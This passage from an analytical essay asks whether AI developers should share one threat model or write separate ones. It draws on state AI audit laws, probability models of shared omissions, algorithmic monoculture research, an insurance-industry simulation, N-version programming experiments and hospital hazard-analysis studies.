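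The Illinois law does set some common terms for all developers. Its definition of catastrophic risk sets nearly the same level of harm as OpenAI's newer framework. It also excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). This comes close to setting a baseline, because under this wording a developer couldn't dismiss a danger just because a rival's chatbot already gives the same answers. Frameworks must also describe how they take account of national and international standards, so if a standards body adopted a common threat model, it could enter Illinois audits without a new law.

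California considered common standards for auditors and then dropped them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the bill's June draft, describes a seven-member state commission that would have written the standards. The version that became law in September, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), has no commission. Instead, a state agency must set up a process by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", and each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. Developers don't have to hire one of these organisations. The agency must promote comparability where practicable, but two organisations could still measure two developers differently.

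A companion law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires anyone who audits compliance with California's AI laws to register from 2029. Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". They must also report anything within the audit's scope that they didn't assess. Like a reporting template, this requirement would reveal skipped tests but not overlooked pathways.

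Some proposals would have outsiders judge the danger. According to the committee's analysis, Anthropic wants independent evaluators to publish whether they agree with a developer's risk estimates. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He compares this to aviation regulation and wants the authorities to be able to block a release. It is hard to see how they could do that fairly if each developer defined its own attacker and baseline.

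Mengesha (2026) makes a related argument about emergencies in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Mengesha proposes a public registry with a library of scenarios, where developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file, in a standard form, what they would do in each one. Mengesha worries that organisations that plan alone may duplicate one another's work, adopt incompatible procedures and leave gaps. Common scenarios would help to find those gaps because each organisation would write its own response to the same scenario. The registry would still cover only the scenarios in its library, which an independent panel with rotating members would choose.

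If developers' answers also became identical, overseers would lose a way to spot omissions. A regulator with five different threat models can notice that only one mentions the invoice-paying agent and ask the other four companies why they left it out. A pass under a common standard may also look like proof of safety when it shows only that the developer met the standard. California's SB 813 accounts for this in lawsuits by treating an audit as relevant evidence that doesn't settle the case.

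### Closer scrutiny of one model

If every developer used the same threat model, outside critics could all examine one document. Suppose there are 20 critics, and each has a one-in-ten chance of noticing a particular flaw. If five developers have separate models and the critics split evenly among them, four read each model, and the chance that at least one of the four notices the flaw is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. If all 20 read a common model, the chance is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent.

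The comparison assumes that all five separate models contain the same flaw. The chance that nobody notices it is then 12 per cent, whether the developers use separate models or a common one. The common model does better because one discovery corrects it for everyone, but five developers who published their models and read one another's corrections could gain as much. If some of the five would never have made the mistake, a common model that contains it is worse for them.

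The catastrophes in AI threat models haven't happened, so researchers can't test the models against experience. Jackson and colleagues contrast this with flood risk, where analysts can test a model against past floods. Researchers can still test parts of an AI threat model, for example by comparing the results of an uplift trial with the estimate it was meant to inform. A common model has a clear advantage here, because such trials are expensive and one good trial would check a number that every developer uses.

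However, developers couldn't publish all of a common model, because a detailed pathway to a biological weapon would help people trying to build one. The workshop's participants favoured releasing general findings widely and sharing detailed scenarios and figures only with trusted technical bodies. Far fewer than 20 people would therefore see the most dangerous pathways.

A single model would also attract pressure from the companies it affects. The workshop's participants, who mostly expected the field to need several models, noted that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's need for consensus had exposed it to governments that preferred cautious estimates of the risk. They expected AI developers to push in the same direction. A company that plays down a danger in its own threat model misleads mainly itself and its regulator. But if it persuaded the panel behind a common model to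 assume 300 AI-assisted frauds a year instead of 600, the payments system's estimated contribution would fall from $500,000 to $200,000 for the company and all its competitors.

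## How does a shared threat model change the odds of missing a harm?

A shared threat model can raise or lower the odds of a disaster, depending on how many developers must miss a harm pathway before it does serious damage and how much their omissions would overlap if they worked separately.

### One pathway and five developers

Suppose five developers each write a threat model for the payments fraud, and each independently has a 0.2 chance of leaving out the invoice-paying agent. The chance that all five miss the agent is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about 1 in 3,000. The chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67.

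If the five developers use one shared model that also has a 0.2 chance of leaving out the agent, both figures become 0.2. Over 20 such pathways, each developer would miss four on average under either arrangement. With the shared model, all five would miss the same ones, whereas if they worked separately, there would be less than a 1 per cent chance that all five would miss any of the 20.

Separate models are better when one discovery can protect everyone. If any developer that finds the invoice agent warns the others or the companies that use such agents, the harm happens only if all five miss it. A shared model raises the chance of that from 0.00032 to 0.2.

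A shared threat model is better when one developer's omission is enough for disaster. A gang that can choose among five AI systems will choose one without the safeguard, and the chance that such a system exists is 0.67 with separate threat models but only 0.2 with a shared one.

Most real harms probably lie between these cases. Suppose the gangs cause $500,000 of damage a year if at least one system lacks the safeguard, and some further amount if all five lack it, because then nobody has warned the victims. Sharing cuts the chance of the $500,000 loss by 0.47 and raises the chance of the further loss by 0.2. Separate models have the lower expected loss only if the further loss exceeds about $1.2 million, or 2.4 times the first.

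These calculations assume that finding a pathway prevents the harm, which is optimistic because a developer can find a pathway and still build a poor test or a weak safeguard. They also assume that the shared model is no better than the separate ones. If outside critics improved it until it left out the agent only one time in 20, both of its figures would drop to 0.05. Where one omission is enough for disaster, that is much lower than the figure for separate models. Where one discovery protects everyone, it is still about 150 times the separate models' figure of 0.00032.

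### What pooling changes

Developers can also search separately and then pool their findings, so that each has the full list. A developer's list then omits the invoice agent only if all five developers missed it, so the chance that at least one list omits it falls from 0.67 to 0.00032, which is also the chance that all five lists omit it. Pooling is better than a shared model whether one omission or five would cause the disaster.

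The result depends on developers accepting what the others have found. Suppose a developer that missed the pathway adds it to its own model nine times in ten after hearing of it, and otherwise dismisses it as far-fetched. The chance that at least one developer still lacks the pathway is then about 0.10, which is half the figure for the shared model but 300 times the figure for perfect pooling.

The odds also depend on how the teams' lists are merged. If one team's proposal is enough to put a pathway on the common list, the probability that the list omits the invoice agent is 0.00032. If at least three of the five teams must propose a pathway, the probability is 0.058, about 180 times as high. The stricter rule would keep out more fanciful pathways, which might suit developers with limited time for testing. But it would also discard pathways that only one or two teams found, and finding those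 is the main reason for having several teams.

### When one cause affects several developers

The assumption that developers miss harms independently is a strong one, because they hire from the same universities, read the same reports and consult some of the same specialists. Reliability engineers have a similar problem with backup equipment, because two pumps can fail together if the same technician assembled both wrongly.

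Their simplest tool is the beta-factor model, which splits a component's failures into those with a cause of its own and those with a cause shared by the whole group. β is the fraction with a shared cause. According to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page in a reliability software manual, the model assumes that a shared cause makes every component in the group fail at the same time.

Suppose a tenth of the developers' omissions have a shared cause, such as an influential report that doesn't mention AI agents. Then β = 0.1, and the shared cause makes all five miss the pathway with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Each developer also has about a 0.18 chance of missing it for its own reasons, so the chance that all five do so separately is 0.18⁵ ≈ 0.0002. The total is about 0.02, or 63 times the figure for independent developers, even though nine-tenths of the omissions are independent.

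Adding developers hardly helps at this point. The probability that every developer misses the pathway is about 0.05 with two developers, 0.026 with three and 0.020 with five. Even a hundred developers couldn't get it below 0.02, since all of them would have read the same report. Halving β would bring the figure for five developers down to about 0.01. An industry that already has several threat modelling teams would therefore gain more from removing something they have in common than from adding another team of the same kind.

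The all-or-nothing assumption is crude, because a report that ignores AI agents might mislead three developers out of five and leave the others unaffected. Engineers have more detailed models that estimate how often a common cause disables two, three or more components, but these require records of past failures, which nobody has for threat models.

### When some pathways are harder for everyone

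Developers can miss the same pathway without contact or common reading, because it is hard to think of. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out the mathematics of this for NASA in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They studied a method in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote of the results. The hope was that the programs would fail independently, as worn-out hardware components often do.

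Eckhardt and Lee imagine a large population of programmers and let θ be the proportion who would get a given input wrong. Two programmers chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ², so the chance of a joint failure over all inputs is the average of θ². That average equals the square of the average θ plus the variance of θ (a measure of how widely its values are spread). Unless every input is equally hard, the variance is above zero and joint failures are more common than independence predicts, even if the programmers never speak to each other.

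In threat modelling, harm pathways take the place of inputs. Suppose each developer misses easy pathways with probability 0.05 and hard ones with probability 0.35, and half of all pathways are hard. The average is still 0.2. Two developers both miss a pathway with probability (0.05² + 0.35²) ÷ 2 = 0.0625, compared with 0.04 if their misses were independent. The difference, 0.0225, is the variance of the miss probability across pathways. For five developers the chance is (0.05⁵ + 0.35⁵) ÷ 2 = 0.0026, about eight times what independence would give, and nearly all of that 0.0026 comes from the hard pathways.

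Eckhardt and Lee had little evidence about how θ varies, so they studied the effects of different assumed distributions. The figures of 0.05 and 0.35 are also invented. Suppose instead that 80 per cent of pathways were obvious to everybody and the other 20 per cent were invisible to everybody. The average θ would still be 0.2, but the chance that all five developers miss a pathway would also be 0.2, so separate work would be no better than a shared model.

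Majority voting is also riskier when a pathway is hard to spot. If 60 per cent of analysts would miss a pathway, a rule that requires three of five teams to propose it would leave it out 68 per cent of the time, which is worse than asking a single team.

*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) explains that later work showed programs can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, because an input that is hard for one method may be easy for another. This could also apply to the two approaches to threat modelling that the Frontier Model Forum recommends, one starting from catastrophes and the other from an AI system's abilities. Suppose analysts who start from catastrophes miss any given pathway with probability 0.05 in one half of the pathways and 0.35 in the other half, and those who start from abilities have the opposite pattern. One analyst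 of each kind would both miss a pathway with probability 0.05 × 0.35 = 0.0175, less than half of the 0.04 expected if their misses were independent. If three of the five developers used one approach and two used the other, all five would miss it with probability 0.00006.

| How the five threat models are made | All five miss the pathway | At least one misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Separately, with independent omissions | 0.00032 | 0.67 |
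| Separately, with a tenth of omissions from a shared cause | 0.020 | 0.64 |
| Separately, with some pathways harder for everyone | 0.0026 | 0.56 |
| Separately, with two approaches that have opposite weaknesses | 0.00006 | 0.69 |
| Together, as one shared model | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Perfect pooling would reduce each figure in the last column to the one beside it. In all four cases, developers who worked separately and then pooled their findings would do much better than developers who shared a single model from the start. How much better depends on facts about real teams, and the best source for those facts is the experiments programmers have run on independence.

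### Five teams with the same evidence

Teams can also think independently but rely on the same evidence. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) measure the chance that several fairly accurate machine-learning models all get the same case wrong. If each model learns from its own data and errs on the case with probability q, then t models all err with probability qᵗ, as with the five independent developers. If all the models learn from one dataset that contains no example of the case, training more of them doesn't help.

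Cohen and colleagues distinguish errors caused by clues missing from the dataset from errors caused by chance in training. If the dataset contains the clue but one training run fails to learn it, another run may learn it. Similarly, a second team that reads the same evidence can catch what a careless first team missed, but it can't find what the evidence leaves out.

The evidence for a threat model might be reports of past frauds. Suppose 1 report in 500 describes a payment that an AI agent made by mistake. A collection of 500 reports has a 37 per cent chance of containing no such case (0.998⁵⁰⁰). If all five developers buy the same collection, there is a 37 per cent chance that none can learn of the problem this way, however carefully they read. If each gathers its own 500 reports, the chance that none has a case falls to 0.7 per cent. Pooling those 2,500 reports would also cut each developer's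 own chance of having no case from 37 to 0.7 per cent.

### How many estimates are five estimates worth?

Developers also need to estimate numbers, such as how many frauds gangs will attempt, and these estimates can be off by a little or a lot. Averaging several estimates reduces error because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out. The benefit shrinks if the estimates tend to be wrong in the same direction.

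Suppose n estimates have the same variance, σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical). The variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n.

The average of m independent estimates would have a variance of σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that the n correlated ones are worth:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

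If five expert panels have a correlation of 0.5, they are worth 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 1.67 independent panels. Suppose a single panel's estimate of the number of AI-assisted frauds is typically off by 100 attempts. Five independent panels would reduce the typical error to 45, but five correlated ones would reduce it only to 77. With a correlation of 0.5, no number of panels can be worth more than two independent ones. Five panels with a correlation of 0.2 would be worth 2.8.

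Correlated panels also look more reliable than they are. Their estimates would typically lie about 71 attempts from the true average of all such panels, because the other half of the variance comes from a shared error that doesn't show up in their disagreements. Close agreement between panels can therefore mean that they are accurate or that they relied on the same source. If the four panels that estimated 200 frauds had all consulted the same database, they would be much weaker evidence against the one that estimated 2,000 than four independent panels would be.

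A single official estimate is the extreme case, with a correlation of 1 between developers. Any error in it pushes all their decisions in the same direction. Developers could partly avoid this problem by averaging several separate estimates before adopting a common figure.

### Can better tools make the whole group worse off?

Even if a standard threat model is better than what a developer could write alone, it may not be best for every developer to adopt it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows how a similar problem can arise in hiring. In its model, two firms each want one worker from the same list of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate than either firm. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the best remaining candidate on its ranking.

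If two firms use the same hiring algorithm, the second to hire gets the algorithm's runner-up. If it had made its own ranking, it would have taken a fresh look at the candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this with a committee filling two posts. Under certain conditions, the committee should make its second hire from a new ranking drawn up the next day, even if the new ranking is no more accurate than the old one.

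They then choose an algorithm that is only slightly better than the firms' own judgment, so that a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does equally well with or without it. Each firm would do better if both went back to their own judgment, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind when it hires first. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than that, both firms use it, even though together they would hire better workers if neither did. The same pattern appears in Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow down all the traffic. The harm occurs in ordinary conditions, without an unforeseen shock.

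The theorem doesn't apply directly to threat models, because two firms can't hire the same worker but two developers can test for the same pathway. The incentive problem still applies. Suppose the industry's model omits a pathway with probability 0.15, and each of five developers' own models independently omits it with probability 0.2. If each developer cares only about its own omissions, all five will adopt the industry's model, because it lowers their individual chance of missing the pathway. The chance that all five miss it then rises from 0.00032 to 0.15.

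### The reply from Hedden and Raghavan

Raghavan later co-wrote a partial defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), with Hedden. They examine several objections and find most of them weak. They take more seriously the objection that many separate judgments contain more information than one, but give three reasons to limit its force.

Separate decision-makers also make similar mistakes. Human recruiters share biases, and algorithms often learn from overlapping data, so diversity helps less than it would if their errors were independent. The beta-factor and Eckhardt–Lee calculations show the same for developers.

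Their second reason is that firms can choose, and they have an incentive to seek new information because a firm profits from finding good workers whom its rivals' algorithm overlooks. Hedden and Raghavan cite a result that limits the damage in one such market. If every firm acts in its own interest, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the actual one. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives a tight bound on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

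This argument is much weaker for threat models. A firm that discovers an overlooked worker gains an employee, but a developer that discovers an overlooked harm may face delays and have to pay for new safeguards. Its competitors benefit from the discovery without paying for it. Missing a route to catastrophe may also be a much larger loss than hiring a second-best worker.

Hedden and Raghavan's third reason, the most useful one here, is that a single model can contain all the information that separate models would have had. They simulated a market with 1,000 candidates, in which each firm's estimate of a candidate was the true value plus random error. They compared firms that all used one ordinary estimate, firms that each used their own, and firms that all used the average of those separate estimates. Over 1,000 runs, firms using the average picked the best workers, firms using their own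 estimates came close behind, and firms sharing one ordinary estimate were further back. The average did best because every decision used all the information, whereas each separate firm used only its own part.

The developers' pooled list is a combined model of this kind. All five would use the same document, but the probability that it omits the invoice agent would be 0.00032 instead of 0.2. The odds of missing a harm depend on how many separate searches went into the common threat model before the developers adopted it. A standard that one committee writes from scratch is closer to the single ordinary model.

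Averaging teams' results works for estimates with ordinary errors. But averaging would bury a pathway that only one team found, so for pathways it makes more sense to accept anything that any team finds. Hedden and Raghavan describe a similar hiring model, in which a candidate gets an offer if any one firm rates them highly enough. As the number of firms grows, this selects the best candidates if very large errors are rare enough, but becomes no better than guessing if they are common. Likewise, a shared list that accepts every proposal would lose its value if teams often proposed absurd pathways, because testers would have to choose among hundreds of them.

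Hedden and Raghavan also warn that combining models may be impractical, because someone must first collect the data and build each one. There would be little point in a hiring algorithm that needed every recruiter's opinion. Pooling threat models has the same drawback, because the five developers would each still do their own initial search. They would therefore lose part of the saving in expert time that makes a common model attractive.

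### Does everyone stop looking at once?

A common model can also stop people from learning, which Hedden and Raghavan consider perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. They simulated people choosing one after another between two options of unknown quality, each picking the one with the better record so far. If the better option does badly at first by chance, people stop choosing it and never discover their mistake.

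This happened more often when everybody saw the same record than when the population was split into groups that each saw only their own. Hedden and Raghavan also proved that, over a long enough period, a single group is more likely than separate groups to fail to identify the better option. Separate groups have several chances to avoid an unlucky start.

Developers face a similar choice when they decide which pathways to investigate. Suppose early trials suggest that AI systems are no help with telephone fraud, perhaps because the test used a poor synthetic voice. A developer might reasonably drop the pathway. But if developers remove it from their shared threat model, all five stop testing it, and none of them will notice if better voices make AI useful for fraud.

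In hiring, competition limits the problem, because firms that can't get the top candidate have to try someone else. Developers don't have to try different pathways, so they are closer to the case in which Hedden and Raghavan think the theorem gives a strong reason to favour separate models. But even a little experimentation can correct the mistake. A common threat model could, for example, set aside part of the testing budget for pathways that developers had dismissed.

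Hedden and Raghavan also discuss gaming, which means improving a score without improving anything else. Developers gain more from gaming if everyone uses one evaluation. If the evaluation averages many different measures, they may gain more from genuine improvement. A developer could train its system to fail with one simulated clerk far more easily than with five clerks designed by different teams.

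### How much agreement is too much?

It would help to know whether real developers already miss the same pathways more often than expected. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show that the answer depends on how much overlap the analyst expects. They re-examined claims that AI language models agree with one another suspiciously often, using the answers of 72 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and of 451 models to about 12,000 harder ones.

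Earlier studies mainly compared the models' agreement with the level expected from their accuracy. Jo and colleagues also accounted for each question's difficulty, since two unrelated models tend to get easy questions right and hard ones wrong. Much of the excess agreement then disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

In the Eckhardt–Lee example, two developers who each find 80 per cent of pathways would agree on 68 per cent of them (0.8² + 0.2²) if their omissions were independent. They actually agree on 72.5 per cent. An analyst who knows only their average success would suspect them of copying, but the extra agreement arises entirely because some pathways are easier to find than others.

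However, analysts usually have to infer a question's difficulty from which models got it wrong. When Jo and colleagues looked only at OpenAI models, the models didn't seem to agree more than difficulty would predict, because any question they all got wrong counted as hard. The excess agreement appeared once the researchers added models from other companies that could answer some of those questions. A group with very similar members can therefore look independent when an analyst compares them only with one another. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any amount of agreement.

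The joint probability that everyone misses a harm is 0.0026 whether the cause is difficulty or imitation, but the cause matters a great deal for the remedy. If nobody could have foreseen a pathway, adding more teams won't help. If only AI developers find it hard to see, and a fraud investigator or an accountant would spot it at once, developers should bring in those people. A fair test of developers' blind spots would therefore have to include analysts from outside the industry.

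### A simulated insurance industry

In *A simulation of the insurance industry*, Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer (2019) simulated an industry that relies on too few risk models. Insurers against natural catastrophes use such models to decide how many policies they can afford to sell. The European Solvency II rules require insurers to use certified models, which has encouraged them to buy from a few specialist companies. In a survey in Bermuda, the share of insurers and reinsurers that used only one company's model rose from 39 per cent in 2011 to 59 per cent in 2017.

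The simulation contains insurers, reinsurers (which insure the insurers), customers and investors. The customers live in four regions with equal risks. Each of the four risk models underestimates the danger in a different region and overestimates it in the other three, so the models are equally accurate. An insurer that relies on a model sells too many policies in the region where that model underestimates the danger.

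Heinrich and colleagues compared industries with one, two, three and four risk models, each spread evenly among the firms. They ran each version 400 times for 4,000 simulated months and used the same sequence of catastrophes in all four, so that luck with the weather couldn't explain the differences. They counted the events in which more than a tenth of firms went bankrupt:

| Risk models in use | Standard safety margin | Standard margin, no reinsurers | Half the safety margin |
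|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4,212 | 4,385 | 22,486 |
| Two | 3,013 | 2,453 | 16,137 |
| Three | 1,981 | 1,686 | 12,419 |
| Four | 1,561 | 1,229 | 10,323 |

Moving from one model to four cut these large failures by 63 per cent in the standard case. The total number of bankruptcy events hardly changed, so diversity mainly stopped firms from failing together, much as separate threat models spread out omissions without reducing their average number. The industry was also healthier in quieter times with four models, as about 68 insurers survived on average instead of 52, and roughly half as many properties went uninsured. In a later summary of the published version, Heinrich, Farmer and Sabuco put the gain in surviving insurers at about 20 per cent.

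The benefit partly reflects how the models were built. Each is wrong about a different region, so when all four are in use, a catastrophe in one region catches at most a quarter of the firms unprepared. If all four underestimated the risk in the same region, the industry would probably do little better than with one model. The simulated insurers are closer to developers with different weaknesses than to developers who have all read the same report. Each simulated firm uses only one model, so the experiment doesn't test pooling models.

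Heinrich and colleagues, whose research was funded by the insurer MS Amlin, call their simulation "an entirely hypothetical world" because they didn't fit it to data from real insurance markets. The number of large failures therefore can't predict anything about real insurers, let alone AI developers, but the comparison between columns is still informative. The safety margin is the capital an insurer holds relative to its estimated loss from a once-in-200-years catastrophe, and the standard insurer holds twice that loss. In an industry with a single risk model, raising the margin from one to two times that loss cut large failures by 81 per cent. Using four models with the thinner margin cut them by 54 per cent. For AI developers, the nearest equivalent to extra capital would be safeguards that work even against a pathway nobody listed, such as limits on how much money any AI agent can move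 without a person's approval.

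## Do teams that work separately miss different things?

Nobody has measured how much AI developers' omissions overlap. Software engineers have measured the overlap between programmers' mistakes, and hospital researchers have compared teams that searched the same process for hazards.

### One specification, 27 programs

The majority voting that Eckhardt and Lee studied is called N-version programming, and it is highly reliable only if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of that assumption in 1986. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* compared 27 programs that students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, had written separately.

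All the students worked from one specification for part of an imaginary anti-missile system. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes, check them against 15 conditions (for example, whether certain points would fit inside a circle of a given size) and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work but let them use any reference books. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers used a different set for each program because a single set might have filtered out mistakes that several students had made.

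They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. A program failed if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the average failure rate was 0.0007, and even the worst program was right on 99 per cent of inputs. But Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 inputs on which two or more programs failed. Independent programs with the same failure rates would have produced about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a blog post from June 2026. More than half of the 1,255 inputs involved failures by at least three programs, and on two inputs eight programs failed.

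Knight and Leveson tested independence with a z-statistic, the gap between the observed and expected counts in standard deviations. Any value above 2.33 was enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level, and theirs was 100.51. Single pairs of programs also failed together more often than chance would explain. For example, one Virginia program failed on 2,297 inputs and one Irvine program on 936, and they shared 325 of those inputs when about two would be expected by chance.

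About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others had to check whether three points lay on a straight line and forgot one of the two possible angles, 0 and 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis. They didn't blame the specification, because researchers had used it in an earlier experiment and corrected its ambiguities.

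Different backgrounds did little to prevent shared mistakes. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, and the student with the most experience of real-time systems made several of the same mistakes as others. The students also gave very similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that some inputs are harder for everyone. Knight and Leveson also suggested that programmers might catch their own unusual mistakes during testing and leave in the ones that most people make. If threat modellers do the same, a developer's internal review would catch its unusual omissions and miss the common ones.

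### The critics and the repeat experiments

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who helped to invent the method, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the students in the experiment had worked too casually, that 200 tests were too few and that a six-page specification left little room for diversity. They also said their own experiments, which used stricter procedures, had gone better.

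Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs were more reliable than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The UCLA team had counted identical faults in the code but hadn't tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when their faults look unrelated. Similarly, two developers could both miss the invoice-paying agent, one because it tests only chatbots and the other because it assumes that every fraud involves a fraudster. A NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities used methods close to UCLA's and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

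Knight and Leveson thought that UCLA's longer specification had made its programs more alike. The specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, and the UCLA team reported that programmers had generally followed the diagrams from top to bottom. A shared threat model that prescribes methods as well as scenarios could also make developers' work more alike.

Both sides could point to some benefit from voting. In the 1986 data, the average failure rate was 0.0007 for one program and 0.00004 for three programs that voted, about 17 times lower. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for three would have been about 0.000001.

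One of the critics, Michael Lyu, later helped to run a larger experiment. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, by Cai, Lyu and Vouk, describes 34 programs that teams of undergraduates in Hong Kong wrote in 2002. The teams used a corrected version of NASA's specification for software that calculates an aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors, some of which may be faulty. NASA's programs had produced more than 21,000 joint failures in about 920,000 tests. Only four of the Hong Kong programs failed in 100,000 tests, and they produced 57 joint failures, slightly fewer than the 63 or so expected if programs with the same failure rates had failed independently.

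However, all the Hong Kong programs had first gone through the same 1,200 or so acceptance tests, which exposed many shared mistakes. Thirteen teams had made the same error in a display routine. Cai and colleagues suspect the teams neglected it because it was easy and less critical. Four teams had left out a step in reading the sensors that 11 of NASA's teams had also left out 17 years earlier. Teams can share a blind spot about something simple. A common test can remove it if somebody already knows the right answers, but nobody has them for threat models.

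Cai and colleagues credit the better result to the cleaner specification, better training and a more disciplined process. These all changed at once, along with the programming language, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Cai and colleagues estimate that voting among three programs reduced failures by a factor of 80 to 330 in the NASA experiment. The figures in Knight and Leveson's reply imply a factor of about 30 for the same experiment.

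Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding systems in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They gave the original specification to 23 AI models, run through five coding tools, and asked each model to write the program in three languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed on the million inputs. On 429 inputs, two or more of the other 21 programs failed.

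| Experiment | Programs | Test inputs | Inputs on which two or more failed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 1,000,000 | 1,255 | 127 |
| Cai and colleagues | 34 | 100,000 | 57 | about 63 |
| Ron and colleagues | 48 | 1,000,000 | 429 | 115 |

The most common mistake in the AI-written programs was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The first can be much larger than the second if the points are nearly in a line. In 87 of the 158 pairs of failing programs from different coding tools, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

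Voting again removed individual errors better than shared ones. The worst program failed on 10,469 inputs, but no group of three programs failed on more than 419. Most groups that failed at all failed on about that many, because at least two of their members made the same mistake.

### What a shared specification can hide

All these teams worked from the same specification, and researchers have long suspected that this causes some of the shared mistakes. Shape of Code reports no known published study that has tested the idea. Ron and colleagues trace some failures to an ambiguous rule about comparing angles, but most came from the circle mistake, which was a plain error in geometry.

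These experiments couldn't have detected a gap in the specification, which matters more for threat models. If the 15 conditions had ignored one type of missile, all 27 programs and the reference program would have ignored it too, and Knight and Leveson would have recorded no resulting failures. They acknowledged that a fault common to all 28 programs would go unnoticed, but considered such a fault very unlikely.

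A shared threat model plays the same role as the specification in the software experiments. Developers who build their own tests from it might catch one another's mistakes, but its omissions would carry over into all their tests, in addition to the kind of shared mistakes that the experiments counted.

### Two hospital teams, two lists

Hazard analysis is closer to threat modelling because teams have to think of what could go wrong. In failure mode and effects analysis, a team maps a process step by step, lists the ways each step can fail, and scores each failure for severity, likelihood and how easily staff would detect it. Hospitals adopted the method from industries such as aerospace.

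Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, examined an exercise from 2009 in which two teams, 14 people in all, analysed the use of two antibiotics at two English hospitals. The teams described the process in the same five main steps. Each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. They also scored the failures so differently that they would have chosen different ones to fix first.

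Together, the teams had found 83 failures, two-thirds more than either had found alone. Shebl and colleagues then compared the lists with three years of incident reports from the hospitals. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most common problem in the reports, which neither team had listed. A consultant who hadn't taken part noticed other omissions, such as checking patients for allergies. Twenty-two incidents is a small sample, and staff don't report everything, but the reports still showed that both teams had overlooked an obvious failure.

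*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two teams at a London service that monitors patients on blood-thinning drugs. Each team had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. One team spent two hours on a structured brainstorm and listed 61 risks. The other spent six hours on a version of failure mode and effects analysis and listed 72. Only 17 of the first team's risks clearly matched something on the second team's list, and another 11 matched in part. The second team gave its highest rating to 12 risks that it thought needed further work, and none of them had a clear match on the first team's list.

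Potts and colleagues estimated the total number of risks with a method ecologists use to count animals. Researchers mark some animals, release them, and later make a second catch. If few animals in the second catch have marks, the population must be large. By this reasoning, the service had about 190 risks, and the two teams had found roughly 110 of them. The method assumes that all risks are equally easy to find. If some are hard for everyone to find, as Eckhardt and Lee's model suggests, the true total is higher.

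The small overlap has other possible causes besides different thinking. The teams used different methods for different lengths of time, and matching the lists took judgement. The two researchers who matched them agreed only moderately at first. A small overlap can also mean that both teams searched badly, so it doesn't show that either list was good.

However, both teams worked from the same diagram of the service's tasks, which the researchers had prepared earlier. It covered only the work that the service directly controlled. Previous investigations had found that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between services, for example through poor communication with family doctors. These risks were largely absent from both lists. Neither team mentioned hygiene or needle safety either, although the clinic takes blood samples. So although the teams thought of very different risks inside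 the diagram, they missed many of the same ones outside it. Critics expect a common threat model to affect AI developers in the same way.

### What if every team asks the same AI?

Teams at different companies may still get their ideas from similar AI systems. Developers could ask language models to suggest harm pathways and to stand in for scarce experts. If five developers did this, they might get fewer than five independent opinions, even if each used its own company's model.

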